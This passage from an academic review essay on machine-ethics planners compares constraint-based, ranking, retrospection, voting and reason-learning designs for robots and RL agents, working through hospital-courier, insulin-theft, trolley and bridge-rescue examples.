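*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) builds a general account on differences of this kind. It measures a moral problem by its breadth, which is how many parties and interactions the agent represents, and its depth, which is how many steps ahead the agent works out the consequences. No agent has the resources for unlimited amounts of both. The paper concludes that ethical theories are efficient strategies for different combinations of the two, rather than competing accounts of moral truth.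 A short list of forbidden states would suit a robot with little time to compute, while a utilitarian calculation would suit one with enough resources to model everybody.

This explains well why a hospital might use commands on one robot and welfare models on another, but it is less neutral between the theories than it looks. Kanwal and colleagues score every strategy by how far it falls short of an ideal agent, which maximises the discounted total of a welfare function over all future states. They don't specify what the welfare function contains, and it can include relations between people, such as inequality, but a strategy can score well only by bringing about good states. The theories stop competing here because all of them are evaluated by the standard of one kind of theory, which judges actions by their results. A divine command theorist doesn't regard a command as an easily computed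 estimate of welfare, and Ross denied that promises matter only for their results.

The questionnaire reading depends instead on the claim that developers who start from different theories notice different things and so write different constraints. The tunnel example gives this some support, since a hospital that relies on recordings has to watch a porter before its robot can use the new route, while one that relies on forbidden states has to remember to ask whether anything in the tunnel should be off limits. The driving simulation gives no support, because the same three researchers wrote all of its contexts with one idea of careful driving in mind. It is unsurprising, then, that the results for two of the theories matched to the second decimal place. Their user study compared the duties framework with reward editing rather than with another theory. A fairer test would give several teams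 of developers the same hospital and a different theory each, and compare the lists of constraints they wrote.

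## Pass-or-fail verdicts compared with ranking policies

A planner could label each policy moral or immoral, or it could rank policies from morally best to worst and choose the best. Researchers are still developing both designs. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a threshold that policies must meet, while *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that chooses the least objectionable policy available.

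The urgent parcel case shows why someone might prefer a ranking. Every policy failed, and a policy that missed the limit by 0.5 got the same verdict as one that never delivered the medicine.

### Refusing to return a policy

Nashed and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a benefit, because when no policy passes, developers have to rethink their technical approach and whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. An act utilitarian planner is always realizable, so it never forces developers to reconsider. Nashed and colleagues warn that its policy may be unfit to deploy, since nothing limits how badly it does at the task.

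A verdict also gives people something definite to check. If the hospital says that the robot's expected penalty is at most 0.5, an inspector can recalculate it. A promise that the robot does as little harm as it can is much weaker, because the amount of harm depends on the alternatives. Svegliato and colleagues recommend documenting a system's moral requirements and limitations for its owners, for example that a car considers pedestrians but not wildlife. A fixed limit is easy to document this way, though they caution that real-world compliance is only as good as the model and the ethical context.

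However, unrealizability is an unreliable warning. The unused loading bay and the missing recording at W each left the courier with no moral policy, while waiting at S forever counted as moral when W was forbidden. A developer who gets no solution still has to find out whether a moral conflict or a gap in the data caused it.

The warning also comes too late if the robot is already working. If a door locks behind it and every remaining option breaks a rule, the robot will still do something, even if it only stops. Stopping in front of a fire exit could be the worst option.

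### Requiring every theory to approve

Svegliato and colleagues suggest handling disagreement among stakeholders by joining everyone's principles with "and". This is easy to compute if the principles are linear, because each one only adds constraints to the linear program. But there may be no policy that satisfies two principles at once, even if each can be satisfied separately.

Suppose one stakeholder at the hospital wants the ward corridor W to be a forbidden state, and another wants act utilitarianism with zero tolerance. At S, they permit:

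| Principle | Ward | Yard | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| W forbidden | no | no | yes |
| Act utilitarianism, tolerance 0 | no | yes | no |
| Both | no | no | no |

The combined constraints set the occupancy of all three actions to zero. The robot starts in S, so the book-keeping equation for S requires these occupancies to total at least 1, and the program has no solution.

Raising the utilitarian tolerance to 0.6 makes waiting acceptable under both theories, so the robot waits forever. No tolerance makes the yard acceptable under both, because the prohibition has none. The utilitarian stakeholder therefore has to make every concession, and would have to even if nine stakeholders were utilitarians and only one wanted the prohibition. Under conjunction, failing any one theory rules out a policy. This suits requirements that everyone regards as essential, but it doesn't settle a disagreement.

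### Least harm, then most good

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) treats ethics as a guideline instead of a strict constraint. A developer lists moral values and marks each as positive (such as honesty), negative (such as greed) or neutral. Every transition in the model then promotes a value, demotes it or doesn't affect it. Promoting a negative value causes harm, and demoting it later repairs harm. Promoting a positive value causes good, and demoting it undoes good.

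The planner first looks for the policies with the lowest harm score:

$$\text{harm caused}-\text{harm repaired}+\varepsilon\times\text{harm repaired},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1$$

Among those policies, it looks for the ones that cause the most good, after a deduction for good undone. In the example, three policies each take three steps. The totals below ignore discounting, and the scores use $\varepsilon=0.1$.

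| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score | Good caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Blue is best, green is second and red is worst, although red does the most good. Without the $\varepsilon$ term, blue and green would tie on both harm and good. The term makes causing harm and then repairing it slightly worse than never causing it, so the agent has no reason to do damage just to repair it.

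A longer version, *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023), adds the task as a last criterion. In each state, the algorithm keeps only the actions that lead to the least harm. Among those, it keeps the ones that lead to the most good, and finally the ones that best serve the task. The paper also re-encodes the three theories that Svegliato and colleagues started with, and its version of virtue ethics handles missing recordings better. With only Ana's recording, the pass-or-fail planner had no solution, because Ana never entered W. Under the ranking, deliberately departing from Ana's route at S causes harm, while slipping off it by accident only undoes good. The robot's actions in W have no moral score, because no recording covers them. The robot therefore takes the yard.

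Under divine command theory, entering a forbidden state causes harm and leaving it repairs harm. If W is forbidden, the robot still waits at S forever, because waiting causes no harm. If the robot has to leave S, the pass-or-fail planner has no solution, but the ranking gives the ward a discounted harm score of 0.19 and the yard 0.019, so the robot takes the yard. This choice is sensible, but the scores are low because driving out of the corridor counts as repairing most of the harm, even though it doesn't help the patients the robot woke.

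This ranking doesn't always separate slight breaches from grave ones either. Stojanovski and colleagues leave differences in importance between values to future work, so each harm counts as 1, and waking two patients would be worse than injuring one. A developer could work around this by attaching several negative values to an injury, but would then be choosing weights. Because the ranking puts harm strictly before good, the smallest reduction in expected harm also outweighs any amount of good.

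A ranking doesn't protect against errors in the moral data either. Stojanovski and colleagues tested their planner on the same driving tasks as Svegliato and colleagues. When a duty required the car to drive slowly in heavy pedestrian traffic, the task value fell by 15.47% on the first trip. Forbidding normal and high speed in heavy traffic should have had the same effect, but the reported loss was zero. The software probably forbade only normal speed, so the car could pass the crowd at high speed and still get a perfect moral score.

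### Looking back from each outcome

Hypothetical retrospection, a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, offers a different way to rank policies. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome and asks whether it could still defend the choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. The method recommends the coin toss. Someone who loses the toss can still defend it because the chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple, while someone who took the apple gave up that chance for very little.

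Kolker and colleagues turn this into a comparison between pairs of outcomes. An outcome of one action raises an objection to an outcome of another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the second outcome violate a moral theory when the first did not?
2. Was the second action expected to violate that theory more than the first?

A utilitarian verdict depends on whether the second outcome was worse and whether the second action had lower expected utility. Comparing expected utility prevents someone who made a good bet and lost from being judged wrong.

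In one test case, a university library system can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student with an exam the next morning. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. If the developer adds a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book is open to an objection. Not recommending it is open to an objection only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the system does not recommend it.

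*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single actions to whole policies and tests it on an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. In a simple two-hour version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. One theory gives each death a utility of −10, and a second prohibits any stealing.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Objection from |
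|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | none |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | utilitarianism |
| Steal | both live | 0.6 | 0 | rule against stealing |
| Steal | one of them dies | 0.3 | −10 | rule against stealing |
| Steal | both die | 0.1 | −20 | rule against stealing |

A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that its outcome faces an objection, summed over the theories. It is 0.84 for waiting, 1 for stealing, and 1.16 for waiting an hour and then stealing. If the theories rank equally, Hal should therefore wait, although stealing would raise his chance of survival from 16% to 75%. If utilitarianism ranks above the rule, it blocks the rule's objections and Hal should steal.

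The paper's experiments use a larger model with 20 ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal also has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house. The experiments treat Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate theories.

| Theories and ranks | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
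|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal and no stealing without compensation, above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |
| Carla, with a cost budget | – | −0.77 | 0 |
| Carla and no stealing, with a cost budget | – | −0.77 | 0 |

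Hal stays at home only when Carla's welfare ranks above his. In every other case, his policy includes theft. With the compensation theory, he also leaves Carla the larger of two sums of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost.

Some arithmetic explains the scores. If Hal needs two steps to reach the insulin, his chance of getting it is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then has 18 steps without insulin and dies in about 85% of those cases, which gives 0.109, the score in the first row. The paper suggests that this score comes from outcomes where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but the arithmetic points to Carla's deaths. The rule against stealing adds 0.128, for a total of 0.237. With compensation, only 30% of thefts face that objection, which gives 0.147. (This total includes the objections from Carla's deaths, so the theories in that row probably had equal rank.)

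Strangely, the rule against stealing blocks a theft that gives Hal a 75% chance of survival but permits an attempt that succeeds about 13% of the time. The rule counts only against outcomes in which Hal actually steals. In the two-hour version, he is sure to get the insulin, so the rule counts against every outcome of stealing. In the larger model, he usually dies before he can steal, so the rule usually does not count against the attempt. Waiting there means almost certain death, so its non-acceptability is close to 1, much higher than that of stealing.

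The two rows with a cost budget clearly show how a ranking can hide a bad answer. The planner considers only policies whose expected cost is within the budget and that have some chance of reaching the goal of Hal having insulin. It then picks the one with the lowest non-acceptability. The budget is useful because it stops an investment system from donating to charity until the business is bankrupt. But in this model Hal can get insulin only by stealing it, so every policy the planner considers breaks the rule. Since none does better than another by that rule, no objection arises, and the chosen policy gets a non-acceptability of zero, the best possible score. A pass-or-fail planner with the same rule and goal would report that no policy passes, which is what the developers need to know.

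The method can also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The planner solved the larger model in less than a tenth of a second, but that model has only 286 combinations of state and time. The paper recommends the current algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Letting theories vote

The planners discussed so far either treat two theories as equal or give one absolute priority over the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) instead give each theory a credence, a degree of belief that it is correct. The agent's designer could choose the credences or base them on a survey of the people affected.

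The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add them up. In the hospital dispute, the utilitarian total is −1.4 for the yard and −2 for waiting. If the prohibition assigns −1 to any action that risks entering W and 0 to waiting, the robot takes the yard when the credence in utilitarianism is above 62.5%. If the prohibition assigns −10 instead, the threshold rises to 94%, even though it still forbids the same actions. Ecoffet and Lehman see no clear way to put such different theories on one scale, so they turn to voting.

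In Nash voting, each theory has a learning agent that learns how to spend votes for or against actions during a run. Every theory gets the same budget of votes, which are then scaled by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on a simulated runaway trolley that will hit up to ten people unless it is diverted towards one. The theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because the agents for both theories spent their whole budgets on their theory's favorite action. Nash voting also failed to find a compromise in a second test, where utilitarianism preferred pushing a large man in front of the trolley and deontology preferred doing nothing. Diverting the trolley towards two people was a reasonable second choice for both theories, but apart from minor artifacts it was never chosen.

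Variance voting does find that compromise. It divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, so every theory has a similar influence before the system applies the credences. However, its decisions can depend on options that neither theory favors, such as the ward. If we treat the choice at S as the robot's only decision, the robot takes the yard when the credence in utilitarianism is above 85%. If the ward route closes, that threshold falls to 50%. While the ward is open, most of the variation in the utilitarian scores comes from how bad the ward is, so dividing by that variation shrinks the difference between the yard and waiting. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would recommend.

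Better engineering can't remove all of these problems. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a deterministic voting system must either let one theory dictate every result, sometimes choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative, or let irrelevant options affect the outcome. Choosing a theory at random in proportion to its credence is also dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favors shutting down the internet forever, an agent that draws a theory at every step will eventually do it.

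Voting also needs numbers that some theories don't supply. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that if a theory only orders actions, each action could receive points for its position, though some theories may fit a strict order of priorities better. But Quinn's two principles of divine command theory only separate what God requires or prohibits from everything else. Once a developer scores a prohibited action as −1, utilitarianism can outvote the prohibition if it has enough credence, a result an absolutist would reject. Pass-or-fail verdicts suit prohibitions, but they fit Ross's theory and utilitarianism less well because both define the right act by comparing it with the alternatives.

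### Measuring how far a policy misses

A developer could keep the limit and also measure how far the best policy misses it. For a duty budget, this takes one extra variable $v$. The planner first solves

$$\min_{\mu,\,v\ge 0}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{expected penalty}\le\tau+v$$

together with the usual occupancy equations. If $v$ is zero, some policy meets the limit and the planner continues as before. If not, it reports that no policy passes, how large the smallest breach is, and which policy causes it. For the urgent parcel, $v$ is 0.5 and the policy is always to take the ward. Developers still get their warning, and a robot that is already working has something to fall back on.

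This works well within one theory, because every breach has the same unit. In the dispute over W, taking the yard breaches the prohibition with probability 0.1, while waiting forever falls short of the utilitarian best by 0.6 at every step, a discounted total of 6. To compare the two, the hospital has to choose an exchange rate. The robot should take the yard if entering W counts as less than 60 units of utilitarian shortfall, and wait if it counts as more. Someone who considers the prohibition absolute would reject any finite rate.

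## Whether compliance without moral reasons is enough

Suppose the hospital settles on a limit and the courier always keeps to it. If a nurse asks why the robot goes through the yard, the only answer the planner supports is that no permitted policy scores higher. A follower of Ross would mention the patients, and a divine command theorist would mention God. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine that reaches the right verdict also needs reasons like these.

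### Four kinds of assessment

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) approach the question through metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure shared by morality, self-interest and other standards. They sort moral vocabulary into four main classes and ask which classes can describe which parts of a reinforcement learning agent, one that learns a policy from rewards.

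| Class | Examples | In ordinary life, describes | In a learning agent, describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required | actions | actions in a state, policies |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better | actions and outcomes | actions in a state, policies, rewards |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate | a person's response | actions in a state, policies |
| Reason-based | reason for, reason against | facts about the situation | rewards |

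Rightness doesn't come in degrees, while goodness and the strength of reasons do. Fittingness concerns whether someone responds correctly to a situation. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, a person can spend money on a plane ticket or give it to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who gives because people are dying responds correctly, but someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes doesn't, even though the charity receives the same amount.

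Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish overall assessments, which take everything relevant into account, from contributory ones, which count for or against an action without settling the matter. Ross's duty proper is an overall assessment, and his prima facie duties are contributory.

Donating is right because people are dying. We need a moral theory to answer the separate question of why their dying is a reason to donate. A utilitarian and a Kantian will answer it differently but agree that you should donate.

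In a learning agent, only the rewards could serve as reasons, and they are poorly suited to the role. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the agent receives a single reward for it. Any two rewards can also be added together, even when the reasons they would represent, such as promises and harms, differ in kind.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Knoks and Slavkovik apply this analysis to a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a scared one. The system inferred a second reward function from demonstrations of the desired play and learned one policy from each reward function. Another component then chose which policy to follow at each move.

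Knoks and Slavkovik object that this design contains no moral standard. The inferred rewards are about −0.97 for eating ghosts and about 0.55 for eating all the dots. These rewards mix the aim of winning with the intended moral rule, so the policy learned from them is neither the best way to play nor the moral one, and there is no principled basis for calling its behavior moral.

The objection to blending moral and other rewards is convincing, because if the dots became valuable enough, the supposedly ethical policy could have Pac-Man eat ghosts to reach them. But Knoks and Slavkovik's remedy, a separate moral reward function, is more than the problem requires. By their own account, right and wrong don't come in degrees, so a list of prohibited acts could also serve as a standard. They accept something close to this for systems that start from norms someone has stipulated to be moral, where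 moral behavior is behavior that complies with those norms.

They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order. One of these values is the agent's own achievement. They say that if this value always ranked last, the agent would choose the most rational policy among the moral ones.

### The same test for policy constraints

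An ethically compliant planner also chooses the most rational policy among the moral ones. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss only reinforcement learning, so extending their analysis to these planners is an inference. If it does extend, the planner avoids Pac-Man's problem because its task reward and ethical context are separate. Its moral principle gives an overall deontic verdict on a whole policy.

The planner represents much less at the contributory level. A list of forbidden states contains no reasons, and neither do recordings of exemplars. Duty penalties come closest to reasons, since several duties can count against entering the same state, each with its own weight. But the constraint adds the penalties into one number per action before the solver starts. If breaking a promise and waking a patient have the same penalty, the solver treats them as interchangeable.

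A developer can still partly explain the courier's route by solving the problem again without the limit. The courier would then take the ward corridor, which shows that the limit kept it out. The explanation is only partial because the model doesn't include a reason for the limit.

Fittingness is a harder test. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a single duty not to disturb patients, the courier robot takes the yard in five of nine runs. In those runs it does what a considerate porter would do, but it had equally good reason to take the yard in the other four, and only a random number made the difference. Under a strict ban, the robot avoids the corridor however much time that route would save, so its compliance is not accidental. But it would also avoid the corridor after the last patient had gone home, unless the model recorded that the ward was empty.

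### A robot that learns reasons

Some researchers have tried to build the contributory level into the machine. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed giving a learning agent a component that works out from reasons which actions are permissible and blocks the rest. Lisa Dargasz developed the idea and built a prototype in a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

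The prototype is a simulated delivery robot that has to cross a river by a narrow bridge. It may bump into someone on the bridge and push them into the water, and people on the shore sometimes fall in. The robot represents reasons as default rules, a device that Dargasz takes from John Horty's work on the logic of reasons. A default rule links a fact to an obligation that holds unless something defeats it:

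- if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off
- if someone is in the water, rescue them

At each step, the simulation supplies the morally relevant facts, and the robot finds the rules they trigger. Two obligations conflict if no available action complies with both. In that case, the rule with the higher priority defeats the other, and if neither has priority, the robot picks one at random so that it can still act. The robot then acts on the remaining obligations, using one trained network to carry out rescues and another to predict collisions so that it can avoid them.

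The robot starts with no rules and learns them through correction. If it drives past someone in the water, a "moral judge" reports the obligation it neglected and the fact that gave rise to that obligation. The robot adds the rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had just acted on. In the tests, the judge was a program that put rescuing people ahead of not pushing them, but Dargasz intends people to take over as judge.

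Jahn, Muskalla, Dargasz and colleagues agree with Ross in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) that an overridden reason doesn't disappear. Even when the robot decides to rescue the swimmer, its record of the conflict still includes the person on the bridge.

But the rules can't explain why a fact is a reason. They can explain a rescue, for example, only by the fact that someone is in the water. Dargasz considers this limit an advantage, because the robot doesn't have to assume that any particular moral theory is true. It also means that a divine command theorist and a utilitarian could train identical robots, so the design doesn't restore the explanation of why an act is required, which the planner lost by leaving out the commander.

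### The bridge tests

In 1,000 test runs, Dargasz's robot always delivered its package. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the robot carried out a rescue every time. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which is also the number of conflicts it detected. The judge's priorities should produce this pattern.

This behavior isn't clearly the best, however. Dargasz also trained an agent on a combined reward, using the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. That agent made a rescue in all 874 runs where one was needed, without pushing anyone. It had learned that the swimmer could stay afloat while it waited one step for the bridge to clear. Dargasz replies that this depends on a quirk of the simulation, and that putting the rescue first is sensible for a judge who doesn't know how long the swimmer has. That is a fair defense of the robot's priorities, but the robot's rules ignore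 probabilities, so it couldn't have used this information even if the judge had known it.

In further runs that all began with a conflict, the swimmer had a 0.1 chance of drowning at each step and a collision had a 0.5 chance of pushing the other person in. The robot made 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed someone 456 times. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 0.3, rescues fell to 413, with 450 pushes. The robot's priorities stayed the same. Dargasz values this stability but accepts that at some point the odds should probably matter. The fixed ranking also has the fault that Knoks and Slavkovik find in the design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, since one reason can outweigh another in one situation and not in the next. (Horty's framework has a version in which reasons can also change the priorities, but Dargasz's prototype doesn't use it.)

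A robot can have the right rule and still break it. Dargasz trained a robot in a world where someone always stood on the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The robot pushed them off 438 times in 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict. Its rule against pushing people hadn't changed, but the network that predicts collisions had learned to flag only those on the left bridge. Correction from the judge wouldn't have helped, because it changes the rules and their ranking, which were already correct.

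An earlier version of Dargasz's robot had the weakness that Svegliato and colleagues find in governors. It learned its delivery route without the block on pushing people. When Dargasz switched the block on, the robot kept trying to enter an occupied bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs that began across the river from its goal. Learning the route with the block in place fixed this.

A planner could use default rules without either problem, provided that its model is accurate. Suppose the courier's state records whether the patients are asleep and whether the parcel is urgent, and the hospital supplies two rules:

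1. If the patients are asleep, don't take the ward corridor.
2. If the parcel is urgent, take the quickest route.

The second rule has priority. Before planning starts, a developer can work out which rule applies in each state and ban the actions that rule excludes. At night, the robot then takes an ordinary parcel through the yard and an urgent one through the ward corridor. No single tolerance could produce both choices. A note beside each ban could record the fact that justified it, but deleting the notes would not change the robot's behavior.

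### The planner as a tool

If the notes make no difference to what the robot does, perhaps they don't need to be in the robot. A lock on a medicine cabinet protects patients without having moral reasons, and on this view the planner is a more complicated lock. The hospital has the reasons, writes them down, and answers for them if something goes wrong. Patients need the robot to stay out of the corridor reliably, and a constraint guarantees that within the model, whereas having an excellent reason did not stop the robot on the bridge from pushing people.

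*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) supports this view with a much stronger claim, that systems built on optimisation can't respond to norms at all and are instruments, not agents. If so, a planner that lacks moral reasons isn't a defective moral agent, because it isn't an agent at all. The case for treating the planner as a tool doesn't depend on that claim, though. Even Dargasz accepts that artificial agents have no motives in the human sense, so putting default rules in the robot wouldn't give it the honest shopkeeper's motive. Knoks and Slavkovik say that being easy to describe in terms of reasons and the other categories counts in a design's favor, other things being equal, but shouldn't be decisive.

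Nashed and colleagues promise only simplified versions of the moral theories, so a planner can omit Quinn's "just because" without falling short of its designers' aims.

This case is strong when the reasons change slowly. If the hospital forbids W because patients sleep there, and the ward later closes for repairs, the staff can see from a written reason that they can lift the ban. If the patients are asleep at some hours and not at others, nobody can revise the list often enough, so the model has to include whether they are asleep. The robot still doesn't need to understand why sleep matters, but the developer has to know the reason to choose the right fact to model.

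### Reasons nobody wrote down

The defence also assumes that developers record their reasons, but Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett report that developers often don't. Much of the design of a decision-making model relies on instinct and expert advice, and publications commonly list the chosen variables without justifying them. Researchers in ethical planning do the same, because they treat the details as placeholders for testing a general rule. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett warn that this justification is inadequate once people intend to deploy the systems. They do think constraints help, because writing one forces a developer to state assumptions that a reward would hide, often in terms that a non-expert can follow.

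Simplifying an ethical framework can also weaken a safeguard against shortcuts, and Nashed and colleagues accept it only if developers disclose it. For small problems, they suggest that a team could build the fullest model possible and then solve reduced versions, so that everyone can see what the reductions left out. They also want standards like those for consumer products, covering a system's origin, testing and hazards.

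A model of how the robot's actions affect other people could also serve as evidence. Nashed and colleagues point out that inspectors could use it to establish whether a system had full information about the possible consequences of a choice. This matters because people judge intended harm differently from accidents. If the courier's model included the chance of waking a patient, the hospital couldn't later say that nobody had foreseen it.

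Omitted features are harder to document because developers may not know they have left them out, though the people who judge a system's decisions can see everything the model omits. Nashed and colleagues propose a catalogue of the variables that developers most often drop, which would record, for example, whether each one is hard to measure or represents a social group.

Default rules don't solve this problem. In Dargasz's design, the judge can cite only facts that the simulation already labels. If a visitor collapses in the yard and the simulation has no label for a collapse, the judge cannot teach the robot that the collapse is a reason to stop.

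Even an accurate model can omit morally relevant facts. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett imagine a planner for a power company that cuts supply to some neighborhoods to balance the load, based on correct probabilities of a shortage in each one. Those probabilities may be high in one neighborhood because the company neglected its equipment for years, and the neglect may follow racial lines. The company could truthfully document that it cut supply there because shortages were most likely there. A reader would find the injustice only by asking why shortages were more likely there, and the model has no variable for the cause.
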